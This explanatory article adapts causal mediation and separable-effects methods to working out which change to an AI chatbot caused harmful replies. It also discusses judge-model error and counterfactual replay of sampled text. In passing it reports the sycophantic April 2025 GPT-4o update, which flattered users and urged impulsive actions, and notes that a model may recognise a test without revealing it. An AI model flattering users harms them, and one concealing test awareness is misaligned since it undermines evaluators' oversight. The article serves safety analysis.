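# Attributing harmful AI behaviour to a component: separable effects and interventions on an expanded graph

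## Why a total effect does not say which part of a cause did the work

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that studies which part of a cause produces its effect, and by what route. The epidemiologist James Robins developed an "interventionist" version of it with the statistician Thomas Richardson and the computer scientist Ilya Shpitser. They treat a cause as a bundle of components that could, in principle, be set separately, and ask how each component would affect the outcome. The method comes from medicine, but the same problem arises when a company changes an AI model and the model starts to behave badly.

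Suppose a developer updates a chatbot with two changes, a new instruction about tone and a new round of training. Before the update, 2 replies in every 1,000 are harmful, and afterwards 10 are (the figures are invented). If both versions receive the same kind of traffic, the difference of 8 per 1,000 is the total effect of the update. It is good evidence that the update caused the increase, but not about which change was responsible. The instruction alone may account for all 8, or the training may. Perhaps neither has any effect alone, and the increase occurs only when both are present. The training might even have added 12 while the instruction removed 4. A developer who wants to keep the harmless change has to know which of these is true, and cannot find out by running more traffic through the same two versions.

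In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

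That assessment is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and "beneficial" referred to other measurements. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may well have had versions with only one change. Even so, one of the changes could have made the model sycophantic by itself without anyone noticing. The rollback did not narrow down the cause either, since it removed every change at once.

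### Treatments, outcomes and what lies between

The vocabulary for such questions comes from medicine. The *treatment* is the cause under study, compared with a stated alternative, and the *outcome* is what the investigator measures afterwards. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, gives the example of Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Suppose we somehow know that he would have lived without the transplant. Then the transplant caused his death. Another patient, Hera, also receives a heart and survives, but she would have survived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her survival.

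Each patient therefore has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. If 1 stands for death and 0 for survival, Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, while Hera has 0 for both. The treatment affects a person when the two values differ. Since nobody both receives and does not receive a heart on the same day, investigators observe only one of the two and generally have to settle for averages over a population. In Zeus's extended family of 20, 10 would die if everyone had a transplant, which makes the average of Y(1) equal to 0.5. The total effect is that average minus the corresponding average without treatment:

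total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the population.

Comparing people who happened to get a heart transplant with people who did not may give a badly wrong answer. If surgeons give hearts to the sickest patients, transplant patients could die more often even when the operation helps. This is called *confounding*, where a common cause, here the severity of the illness, influences both the treatment and the outcome. In a *randomised comparison*, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. Software companies do much the same in an A/B test by giving the new version to a random share of users. Without randomisation, the keenest users might pick up the new version first and also ask the riskiest questions.

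A *mediator* is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns smokers to continue or quit. The investigators record who has high blood pressure after one month and who has had a heart attack by the end of the third month. Blood pressure is the mediator. A *causal diagram* of the trial has an arrow from smoking to blood pressure, another from blood pressure to heart attack, and a third directly from smoking to heart attack, which represents every other route. Such diagrams date back to the geneticist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s (Richardson, 2022, *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*). Investigators make the strong assumptions in these diagrams by leaving arrows out. Without the third arrow, for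 example, the diagram would mean that smoking harms the heart only by raising blood pressure.

A total effect combines the effects of all the routes from a cause to an outcome, and these can offset each other. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl recalls the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. A trial might find almost no total effect among women who would otherwise often become pregnant and a clear harmful effect among women who would not, even though the pill's direct action on the blood would be the same in both groups. Someone who knew only the total effect in the first group would badly underestimate the pill's harm to the second.

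Comparing smokers and quitters who have the same blood pressure is a common way to look for an effect of smoking by other routes, but it can give biased answers, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. The coin toss decided who smokes, but not who has high blood pressure. A quitter whose blood pressure is high despite quitting may well have another problem, such as a family history of heart disease, that itself raises the risk of a heart attack. That quitter is not comparable to a smoker with the same reading, so the benefit of randomisation is lost. Robins and Greenland also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person has both exposures in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

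### The nicotine-free cigarette

Smoking always delivers nicotine together with many other substances. In a trial of quitting, smokers get both and quitters get neither, so nobody in the data had one without the other. Robins and Richardson imagine, along lines Pearl had suggested, that a new process removes all the nicotine from tobacco and that production of a nicotine-free cigarette can begin next year. They want to predict now, from the old trial, how many smokers would have heart attacks if they all switched.

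Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, that the other substances act on the heart directly without changing blood pressure, and that no unmeasured factor influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. Then a person who smokes the new cigarette has the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the toxin exposure of a smoker. In the old trial, the quitters show what blood pressure is like without nicotine, and the smokers show how often heart attacks occur at each level of blood pressure when the other toxins are present. An investigator can combine these to estimate how often heart attacks would occur with the new cigarette, even though no one has smoked it yet.

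"What would a nicotine-free cigarette do?" is a clearer question than "How much of the harm from smoking goes through blood pressure?" The first is about a product, while the second is hard to pin down because it is unclear how anyone would block that route and leave everything else unchanged. In his lecture, Richardson treats the direct effect of smoking as the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking, and the indirect effect as the effect of regular cigarettes compared with nicotine-free ones. The two add up to the total effect, and neither comparison requires anyone to set a patient's blood pressure. Robins and Richardson point out that once the product exists, investigators can test the prediction by having a random sample of people smoke it.

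Until then, the prediction for the new cigarette depends entirely on the suppositions. Robins and Richardson write that the facts about nicotine are "(somehow) known", and the "somehow" is a fair warning that they may not be. If nicotine also harmed the heart other than through blood pressure, the prediction would be wrong. The old trial could not reveal the mistake, because everyone in it had both components or neither.

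### From the pure direct effect to separate components

This way of asking the question took almost thirty years to develop. In 1992, Robins and Greenland introduced the pure direct effect, such as the effect smoking would have on heart attacks if each person's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without smoking. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015) trace the idea's later development in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001, renamed it the natural direct effect, and proved that it can be calculated from data on treatment, mediator and outcome under some further assumptions about potential outcomes. No experiment on those three variables can test the assumptions, and statisticians still argue about them.

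Pearl illustrated why this quantity is useful with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective without the side effect. Pearl recognized that the manufacturer's decision could be added to the model as a separate variable, but he considered it an advantage of his analysis that "such unnatural modeling techniques can be avoided".

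Robins and Richardson (2010) instead added the extra variables, one for nicotine and one for everything else. They found that Pearl's formula then gives the result of an intervention that someone could carry out, without his untestable assumptions. Their approach requires knowledge about the components instead, such as that nicotine acts only through blood pressure. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) developed this into a general theory, and the book version appeared in a 2022 volume on Pearl's work. The resulting quantities are usually called *separable effects*, a term Richardson credits to Stensrud.

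### How a language model produces a reply

Applying the cigarette question to a chatbot requires a rough idea of how a developer's choices affect a reply. A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. For ChatGPT, OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The choice of signals and how much each one counts affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data at this stage of the April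 2025 update.

A released model's weights normally stay fixed until the next update, but the *prompt*, which is everything the model receives before it answers, varies between conversations. A prompt usually contains the developer's system instructions and the user's message, and often text that the software has retrieved from a file or a web page. The model turns the prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and other parts that transform the numbers at each position. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful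 one the next, so investigators mostly work with the rate of harmful replies.

As a causal diagram, in outline:

training data and rewards → weights → internal values → reply

prompt → internal values

The internal values are the numbers that the layers compute while producing a particular reply. They are mediators for both the prompt and the training, because each can affect what the model writes only through these values.

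An investigator can try to split a cause at three places. In the prompt, they can change a single instruction and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Inside the network, they can overwrite the output of one attention head while the others compute as usual. In training, they can drop some of the examples, or one of the reward signals, and retrain the model.

The GPT-4o episode involved two of these places. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's main explanation for the sycophancy was the reward signals, so an engineer who blamed the old system prompt because changing it helped would probably have been wrong.

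## Stating the question: which output, compared with what, and who can change what

A complaint that "the new instruction made the chatbot harmful" may refer to one reply that a user reported or to the share of harmful replies in a month of traffic. It also doesn't specify what the chatbot should have had in place of the instruction, and people may disagree about which replies are harmful. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers who study the insides of language models to begin by stating the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. In one of their examples, an investigator finds that overwriting certain internal values makes a model refuse more often across a set of prompts. This does not establish that the same change would have stopped one particular harmful reply, because a claim about a single past event needs stronger evidence than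 a claim about an average.

### The outcome and the judge

A rate of harmful replies is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful requests, and they refused between 79% and 93% of the time. About an eighth of the requests were for copyrighted text, and the models fully complied with these 46% of the time. Without them, the same models would have looked much safer. Ordinary traffic contains few such requests, so a rate from a test like this cannot substitute for a deployed chatbot's rate of 2 or 10 per 1,000.

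Nobody can read a million replies, so developers usually have another model, a *judge*, label them. Two numbers describe its errors. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless replies that it lets through. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how these errors distort a rate. If θ is the true rate, the judge will on average report

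p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If a judge flags 95% of harmful replies and passes 99% of harmless ones, a rise in the true rate of harmful replies from 2 to 10 per 1,000 raises the flagged rate from 11.9 to 19.4 per 1,000. The measured difference of 7.5 is close to the true difference of 8, but the fivefold increase looks like an increase of about 60%. Before the update, about five out of six flagged replies are harmless.

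An investigator who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. Comparing the two versions becomes unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between them. If its specificity fell from 99% to 98% on the new version's replies, the measured rate would rise by 10 per 1,000 even if the true rate had stayed at 2 per 1,000.

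A change of tone could have this effect. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in other styles. One widely used classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten to read like stories, although the human labels did not change. An instruction to tell stories could therefore make a chatbot seem safer when it had only made the harm harder for the classifier to detect.

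Fiedler found a case in which such errors reversed a comparison. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on biology exam questions, but two judges scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points below the other. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the mistake worse. Correcting each model separately with human labels got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large. The same arithmetic applies when judges mark answers as harmful or harmless instead of right or wrong. Investigators should have people label a sample from each version they compare, and should distrust small differences even then.

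Judges' error rates depend on the judge and on the replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. Newer judges do far better on clear cases. Those in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were about 97% accurate overall when deciding whether answers were correct, but only 60% to 70% accurate on ambiguous ones. Much of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o episode would probably count as ambiguous, since someone has to decide when validating a user's anger becomes harmful.

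### The contrast

The result can change completely with the alternative that the investigator chooses. Imagine that a company replaces one line of its chatbot's system instructions, "Be encouraging", with "Agree with the user wherever you can". Another line, a rule against helping with dangerous requests, stays in place. The company then runs the same prompts under four sets of instructions (the figures are invented):

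| System instructions | Harmful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| "Agree with the user wherever you can", plus the safety rule | 10 |
| "Be encouraging", plus the safety rule | 10 |
| "Answer in English", plus the safety rule | 2 |
| None | 12 |

The new line has no effect compared with the previous version, but it accounts for 8 of the 10 harmful replies when compared with a neutral line. The instructions even appear to prevent harm when compared with an empty prompt, because emptying the prompt also removes the safety rule.

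All three results are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. An engineer looking for the cause of a recent increase needs the comparison with the previous version, and in this case should look elsewhere for the cause. A company deciding whether its chatbot should encourage people at all needs the comparison with the neutral line. An empty prompt is easy to run but a poor way to learn about one line, because it also removes the rest of the prompt.

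Training data raises the same choice. A model trained on a batch of suspect examples could be compared with one trained with those examples removed, or with one trained on harmless examples in their place. These two comparison models may behave differently for reasons other than chance variation between training runs.

### Asking about one reply when replies vary

Larsen also measured how much replies vary. He ran each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four *temperatures*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. At temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable word, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of the prompts. The judge caused some of those changes, and small differences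 in how the hardware rounds numbers probably explain others.

Deleting an instruction and rerunning the prompt once is a poor test of whether the instruction caused a harmful reply. If the prompt produces harmful replies 40% of the time with or without the instruction, then 60% of the time the second reply will be harmless and the instruction will wrongly appear to have caused the harm.

Two research groups have proposed holding the luck constant. In the method of Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, the program gives every candidate word t a random number U(t) from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the word with the largest value of

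log P(t) + U(t)

where P(t) is the model's probability for that word. This produces each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The program can save the random numbers, change the prompt and use the same numbers again.

Suppose a harmful reply begins with "Sure" and a refusal with "Sorry". With the instruction, "Sure" has probability 0.4 and "Sorry" 0.6; without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The model picks the word with the higher total when a random number is added to the natural log of each probability. If the random numbers are 1.0 for "Sure" and 0.3 for "Sorry", the totals with the instruction are 0.08 and −0.21, so the model complies. Without the instruction they are −0.61 and 0.08, so it refuses. The instruction therefore changed this reply from a refusal to a harmful one. If the random number for "Sure" had been 2.0, the model would have complied both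 times.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story about Captain Lyra, who loses everything she loves. They renamed her Maeve and generated the story again with the same random numbers. The new story began with the same words but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love, so even changing a name can alter a reply much later in the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing, changing the score the prompt asks for while keeping the text close to the original.

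In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer random numbers that could have produced a reply when the original ones weren't saved, then replay them through an altered model. In one test, they used a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The edit was meant to change only the city, but a sentence about the museum's founding in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one about its founding in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

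Sander Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), objects to replaying the draws as a general answer to "what would the reply have been?". He proposes running the model again on the other prompt, as many times as necessary. In the example above, this gives "Sure" 20% of the time, whereas replaying gives it 50% of the time, averaged over all the random numbers that could have produced the original "Sure".

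The gap arises because the Gumbel method is biased towards the model's original answer. Beckers gives the example of 1,000 answers that are equally likely under both prompts. A replay returns the original answer every time, while a fresh run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it. That bias is useful to someone who wants a similar text with one thing changed, but it hinders an investigator looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply.

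The answer also depends on how the program turns probabilities into words. Other procedures would produce "Sure" and "Sorry" at the same rates but give a replay figure anywhere from 0% to 50%, and no test of the model's outputs could show which figure is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and defend their choice mainly by pointing to its long use in research on human decisions. Modelling the real random-number generator would not help much. Beckers imagines one that takes its starting value from the clock, so what the model would have written depends on what day it is.

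Beckers proves that his simpler answer follows if the draws are treated as truly random. Every word depends on the whole prompt, so what happened under one prompt gives no information about the draws under another. At temperature zero there are no draws to hold fixed, and the two methods give the same answer.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise the separate problem that replaying preserves words when the investigator cares about meaning. In their example, a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the bear were a lion and option 2 meant facing it, a replay would favour option 2 and make a cautious player reckless. Their method carries over a description of the choice, such as "cautious", and requires only samples from the model.

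For attributing harm, Beckers's approach seems the better default because it does not rest on an assumption that nobody can check. However, it turns a question about one reply into a question about a rate. For example, an investigator can report that the instruction raised the chance of a harmful reply to this prompt from 20% to 40%. The probability that this particular harmful reply would have been harmless without the instruction, which statisticians call the probability of necessity, is 80% on Beckers's reading. If we assume instead that the draws would have stayed the same, it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

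The dispute doesn't affect average rates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that shared and independent random draws give the same average difference between two models. Shared draws can need up to 75% fewer samples to estimate it, because chance accounts for less of the difference within each pair of replies. Rankings based on which of two replies a reader prefers can still depend on whether the draws are shared. Exact replay is also hard on a commercial server. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that traces most of the unpredictability to changing load, which alters how many requests the server processes together.

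### Who can change what

Joshi and colleagues compare an investigator to someone holding two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, what an investigator can learn about a chatbot depends on what they can do to it. The table shows what is usually possible, though services differ.

| | Prompt text | System instructions | Internal values | Training data | What remains |
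|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a chat service | Own messages and files | At most some preferences | No | No | Rewording and repeating prompts |
| Company building on a hosted model | Yes | Its own, but not any the developer adds | No | Sometimes can add examples, but not remove any | Comparing the versions on offer |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by retraining | Approximations where retraining costs too much |
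| Outside investigator, hosted model | Yes | Usually the same as a company | Only if the developer agrees | No | Asking the developer to run a comparison |
| Outside investigator, downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can add examples; removal needs the original data | Testing smaller models trained on known data |

When a model's weights are downloadable, people can test it without the software that normally surrounds it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek R1 found that it would not criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people ran the weights on their own machines. CSET concludes that a filter around the model caused the refusals. The comparison points to the hosted service, but it alone does not show that a filter was responsible, because moving the weights to another machine may also change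 the system instructions and the sampling settings.

Outsiders seldom have that much access to the leading commercial models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers and governments, argues that evaluators need access to the values computed inside a model, partly because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not grant such access because it could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes a system that would let evaluators take measurements inside a model without seeing its weights.

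Someone who cannot set a component can still study the others, but the results hold only for the setting that component had at the time. A user might find that one phrase doubles the rate of harmful replies under that day's system instructions, but the phrase might do nothing under different ones. To learn more than this, the user needs records from a time when the hidden instructions changed, or assumptions about how they act, like those about nicotine and blood pressure.

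## Splitting the treatment and drawing the expanded graph

An ordinary causal diagram has no place for assumptions about nicotine, because it shows smoking as a single variable that is either on or off. Robins and colleagues solve this with an *expanded graph*, which shows the parts of the treatment as separate variables. An investigator starts from the ordinary diagram, with treatment A, and makes three changes:

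1. Add the components, A(1), A(2) and so on up to A(p), and draw an arrow from A to each. A component can take the same values as A, and in the existing data it always equals A.
2. Delete every other arrow that leaves A.
3. For each variable that A used to affect directly, decide which components affect it, and draw those arrows instead.

The rest of the diagram stays as it was. In the trial of quitting, A is smoking, M is blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. Robins and colleagues split A into N, for nicotine, and O, for everything else in the cigarette:

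smoking (A) ⇒ nicotine (N) → blood pressure (M) → heart attack (Y)

smoking (A) ⇒ everything else (O) → heart attack (Y)

The double arrows stand for a fixed relation. Every smoker in the trial has N = O = 1, and every quitter has N = O = 0. The single arrows are claims about the human body that could be wrong. A nicotine-free cigarette has N = 0 and O = 1, so the outcome of interest is Y(n=0, o=1).

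Two of the suppositions behind the prediction for the new cigarette appear here as missing arrows, one from N to Y and one from O to M. Written out, they are the *no-direct-effect conditions*:

- Nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, so Y(n, o, m) = Y(o, m).
- The other substances do not affect blood pressure, so M(n, o) = M(n).

Here M(n, o) is the blood pressure a person would have with nicotine set to n and the rest set to o, and Y(n, o, m) is the outcome if someone also set the blood pressure to m.

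In this form the conditions apply to every individual, but the calculation needs only a weaker version that applies to the population as a whole. The other substances may raise some people's blood pressure and lower other people's, as long as the overall distribution stays the same. Among people with a given blood pressure, the rate of heart attacks must not depend on nicotine.

The components must also add up to the whole treatment, so that setting both N and O to 1 has the same effect as smoking. This is true by definition when O means "everything else". It probably wouldn't be true if we split smoking into nicotine and tar, because cigarette smoke also contains carbon monoxide and many other substances.

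We need to identify only one component, because the treatment itself can then serve as the other. Robins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a poor district where shops already sell it. People in the trial get the drug or a placebo at random and can visit a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and have no clinic. Being in the trial therefore combines a different way of getting the drug with access to a clinic. Clinic access is easy to set separately, since a charity could open a clinic for people outside the trial, and we don't have to specify what the other component is.

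The conditions still apply to both parts. Apart from the clinic, being in the trial must not affect eyesight except by changing who takes the drug. The clinic must not affect who takes the drug, so people outside the trial would have to decide whether to take it before they heard about the clinic. Similarly, a developer who suspects one line of a long prompt has to say what the prompt would be without that line, but does not have to sort the remaining lines into components.

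### One component for every arrow

The investigator has more to decide when the treatment affects several variables. Suppose that smoking also changes body weight, and that weight affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. The change in weight may come from nicotine alone, from the other substances alone, or from both. Each possibility gives a different expanded graph, and at most one of them is right about real cigarettes. The first two lead to different formulas for the nicotine-free cigarette. Under the third, the investigator cannot use the old trial to predict that cigarette's effects.

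An *edge-expanded graph* avoids the decision by giving every arrow that leaves A its own component. In this example, A(1) would directly change only weight, A(2) only blood pressure and A(3) only heart attacks. Every ordinary diagram has exactly one edge-expanded graph. If that graph is correct and has no hidden common causes, an investigator can use the old data to calculate the result of any combination of its components. The method is tempting because the investigator can draw the graph without knowing what is in a cigarette.

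It is hard to say what the three components are. Robins and colleagues suggest that A(1) might be tar, A(2) nicotine and A(3) everything else. If each had only its own direct effect, a manufacturer could in principle leave out any of them. But a single substance might easily change both weight and blood pressure, and then no one could separate A(1) from A(2). Robins and colleagues accept that the components may have no clear meaning and that a graph with many of them is unlikely to match what an investigator knows about the treatment, so they keep such a graph mainly as a formal device.

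The edge-expanded graph may also be unsuitable for the original question. If nicotine and the other substances both change weight, no relabelling of A(1), A(2) and A(3) will represent a cigarette that contains one without the other. The calculation will still produce a number, but it won't be the rate of heart attacks among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes.

### What makes a component more than a label

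Components that fit the diagram are easy to produce. For example, someone could make two copies of the column in the trial's spreadsheet that records who smoked, and label one "nicotine" and the other "everything else". The diagram implies that among people with the same value of O and the same blood pressure, N carries no further information about heart attacks. The two columns pass this check whatever their labels, because they contain the same numbers. Robins and colleagues warn that such agreement is a tautology and is no evidence about what would happen if someone set N and O to different values.

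The labels are easy to reverse. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) summarises the cigarette example with the roles swapped, so that nicotine acts directly on the heart and the other substances act through blood pressure. Applying the usual formula to the old trial gives the same number under either diagram. That number is the heart attack rate for a cigarette without nicotine if the original diagram is right, but for nicotine without the rest of the cigarette if the reversed one is. Only knowledge from outside the trial can show which interpretation is correct, if either is.

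A split is therefore meaningful only if someone can say what setting one part alone would involve. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2021) require this in *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings*. Under their definition, the components must be equal in the observed data, but a future study must in principle be able to give them different values.

For example, a company might want to split the instruction "Agree with the user wherever you can" into warmth and deference. It could write "Be warm, but tell users when they are wrong", which corresponds to the nicotine-free cigarette. The new instruction might make a model colder as well as less deferential, but the company has at least said what the split means. If nobody could think of wording that would change one without the other, "warmth" and "deference" would not yet name separate parts of the instruction.

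Medical researchers often supply this kind of detail unprompted. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating Questions to Estimands in Randomized Clinical Trials with Intercurrent Events*, report that investigators tend to explain their interest in a mechanism by describing modified treatments. In one of their examples, cancer immunotherapies may cause the body to make antibodies against the drug. A manufacturer would naturally want to know whether those antibodies weaken the drug, because it might be able to redesign the part that provokes them.

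### Oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer

The components need not be physical ingredients. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed a randomised trial of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen. DES suppresses testosterone, which is thought to reduce deaths from prostate cancer. It also makes the body produce more clotting factors, which is thought to increase deaths from cardiovascular disease.

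These two effects make the total effect on cancer deaths hard to interpret, because a man who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of prostate cancer. In an invented trial with 1,000 men in each arm, 100 men on the drug and 200 on placebo die of prostate cancer within three years. Another 150 men on the drug and 50 on placebo die of other causes. The drug may have protected 100 men from the cancer. Or it may have had no effect on the cancer and killed 100 men who would otherwise have died of it.

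Stensrud and colleagues therefore split DES into a component that directly affects deaths from prostate cancer and another that directly affects deaths from other causes. They then asked how many men would die of prostate cancer on a hypothetical drug with only the first component. The real trial had assigned 502 patients to four arms, and they used the 127 on placebo and the 125 on high-dose DES. They adjusted for age, daily activity, haemoglobin level and previous cardiovascular disease, and estimated the three-year risk in two ways (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

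| Treatment | Risk of death from prostate cancer, modelling both causes of death | The same risk, reweighting patients |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 14% (8 to 20) | 17% (10 to 24) |
| Hypothetical drug without the cardiovascular component | 15% (9 to 21) | 18% (10 to 26) |
| Placebo | 21% (15 to 28) | 23% (17 to 35) |

By the first method, DES lowers the risk by 7 percentage points and the hypothetical drug lowers it by 6. The remaining point of apparent benefit comes from men dying of something else first. The second method gives 6 points for DES, 5 for the hypothetical drug and 1 for the remainder. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that DES reduces deaths from prostate cancer mostly by suppressing testosterone.

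With about 125 men in each arm, the intervals are too wide to rely much on the exact division. The estimates also assume that the four adjustment variables cover every common cause of the two kinds of death. Smoking, for instance, could raise the risk of both, and it was not one of the four.

DES is a single molecule, so no manufacturer could make it without its "cardiovascular ingredient". Stensrud and colleagues argue that the hypothetical drug still has a clear meaning because other treatments come close to it. They point to castration and drugs called LHRH antagonists, which stop testosterone production and which they assume do not increase cardiovascular risk. To get the opposite combination, a doctor could give testosterone along with DES, which would cancel the effect on the cancer and leave the effect on clotting.

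In their 2021 paper, Stensrud and colleagues extend the results to pairs of treatments that are not parts of the original, as long as giving both has the same effect as giving the original. This makes the method much more widely applicable, but a stand-in needs more justification than a physical part. Someone who removes nicotine from a cigarette knows that the remaining substances were in the old cigarette, while someone who replaces DES with castration has to argue that castration affects prostate cancer just as DES does and has no effect of its own on the heart.

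Some splits can be described but not carried out. Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces deaths and may also reduce dementia, and both effects seem to work through cholesterol in the blood. To separate them, Stensrud and colleagues imagine a bioengineered device, implanted in the brain, that would carry cholesterol past the smallest blood vessels. It would protect those vessels as a statin might, without affecting the rest of the body. They consider the effects of this split well defined, and think that describing the device could help researchers agree on what a "protective effect" against dementia means. But they warn that it is much harder to judge whether the no-direct-effect conditions hold for a component that nobody can make.

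A real component can also act through more than one route. The 2021 paper considers intensive treatment for high blood pressure, which may injure the kidneys. One component acts on receptors in the kidneys, and the other is the rest of the treatment, some of which lowers blood pressure throughout the body. This second component affects kidney injury in two ways. Low blood pressure can damage the kidneys by reducing blood flow to them, and it can also affect the risk of death, which changes how many patients live long enough to have a kidney injury.

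In this example the split does not separate the treatment's direct effect from its indirect one, although many investigators would have wanted that. Stensrud and colleagues call this *partial isolation*. Under *full isolation*, each component affects the other's outcome only through its own. They point out that the comparison is still useful to a doctor because it shows what would happen if patients received the intensive treatment without the component that acts on the kidneys.

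### Can a group attribute be split?

Suk and Lyu apply the method to a harder case, where the treatment is a characteristic such as gender. Test designers want to know whether an exam question is unfair to a group, meaning that people in the group do worse on it than others of the same ability. On a 1980s SAT maths question about basketball, about 27% more boys than girls gave the right answer. Because it is unclear what it would mean for a particular girl to have been a boy, Suk and Lyu ask how she would have answered with the exposure to sport that was typical of boys. Researchers could test this by giving some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball before the exam.

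A second example has two components. A 2019 algebra question in New York required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Students still learning English may do badly on it because they don't know these words, or because they have learned less algebra from lessons in a language they only partly follow. Only the first reason makes the question unfair. A vocabulary session before the exam would change the first component, and a maths teacher who speaks the student's language would change the second.

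These are real interventions, so the components pass the test that two copied columns fail. The method also requires the components to always equal the group attribute in the data, and it is much less clear that they do. For the basketball question, this means every boy had high exposure to sport and every girl had low exposure. Suk and Lyu think this probably held strictly in the 1980s, but plenty of girls played basketball then.

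Their general defence is that a social category is a "bundle of sticks", an idea other scholars have applied to race. On this view, gender is made up of roles, expectations and experiences, so it is not separate from them. This may describe gender well, but it does not show that every girl in the data had the typical experience. If some did not, that helps the investigator, because the data then include girls with high exposure and boys with low exposure. Suk and Lyu suggest analysing such data as four groups, which removes the need to assume that the components always coincide.

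Their analysis of real data avoids the problem in a less satisfying way. They used answers from 2,200 American adults to a 12-question maths test, and examined two wordy questions, one about taxi fares and one about a bookseller's profit. The group attribute was a high or low English-language background, and the component was proficiency in English vocabulary. They measured proficiency by dividing people at half the maximum score on a vocabulary test, and treated the group attribute as identical to proficiency. After adjusting for income and college education, they found that the group affected the answers to both questions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012), which they attributed to vocabulary.

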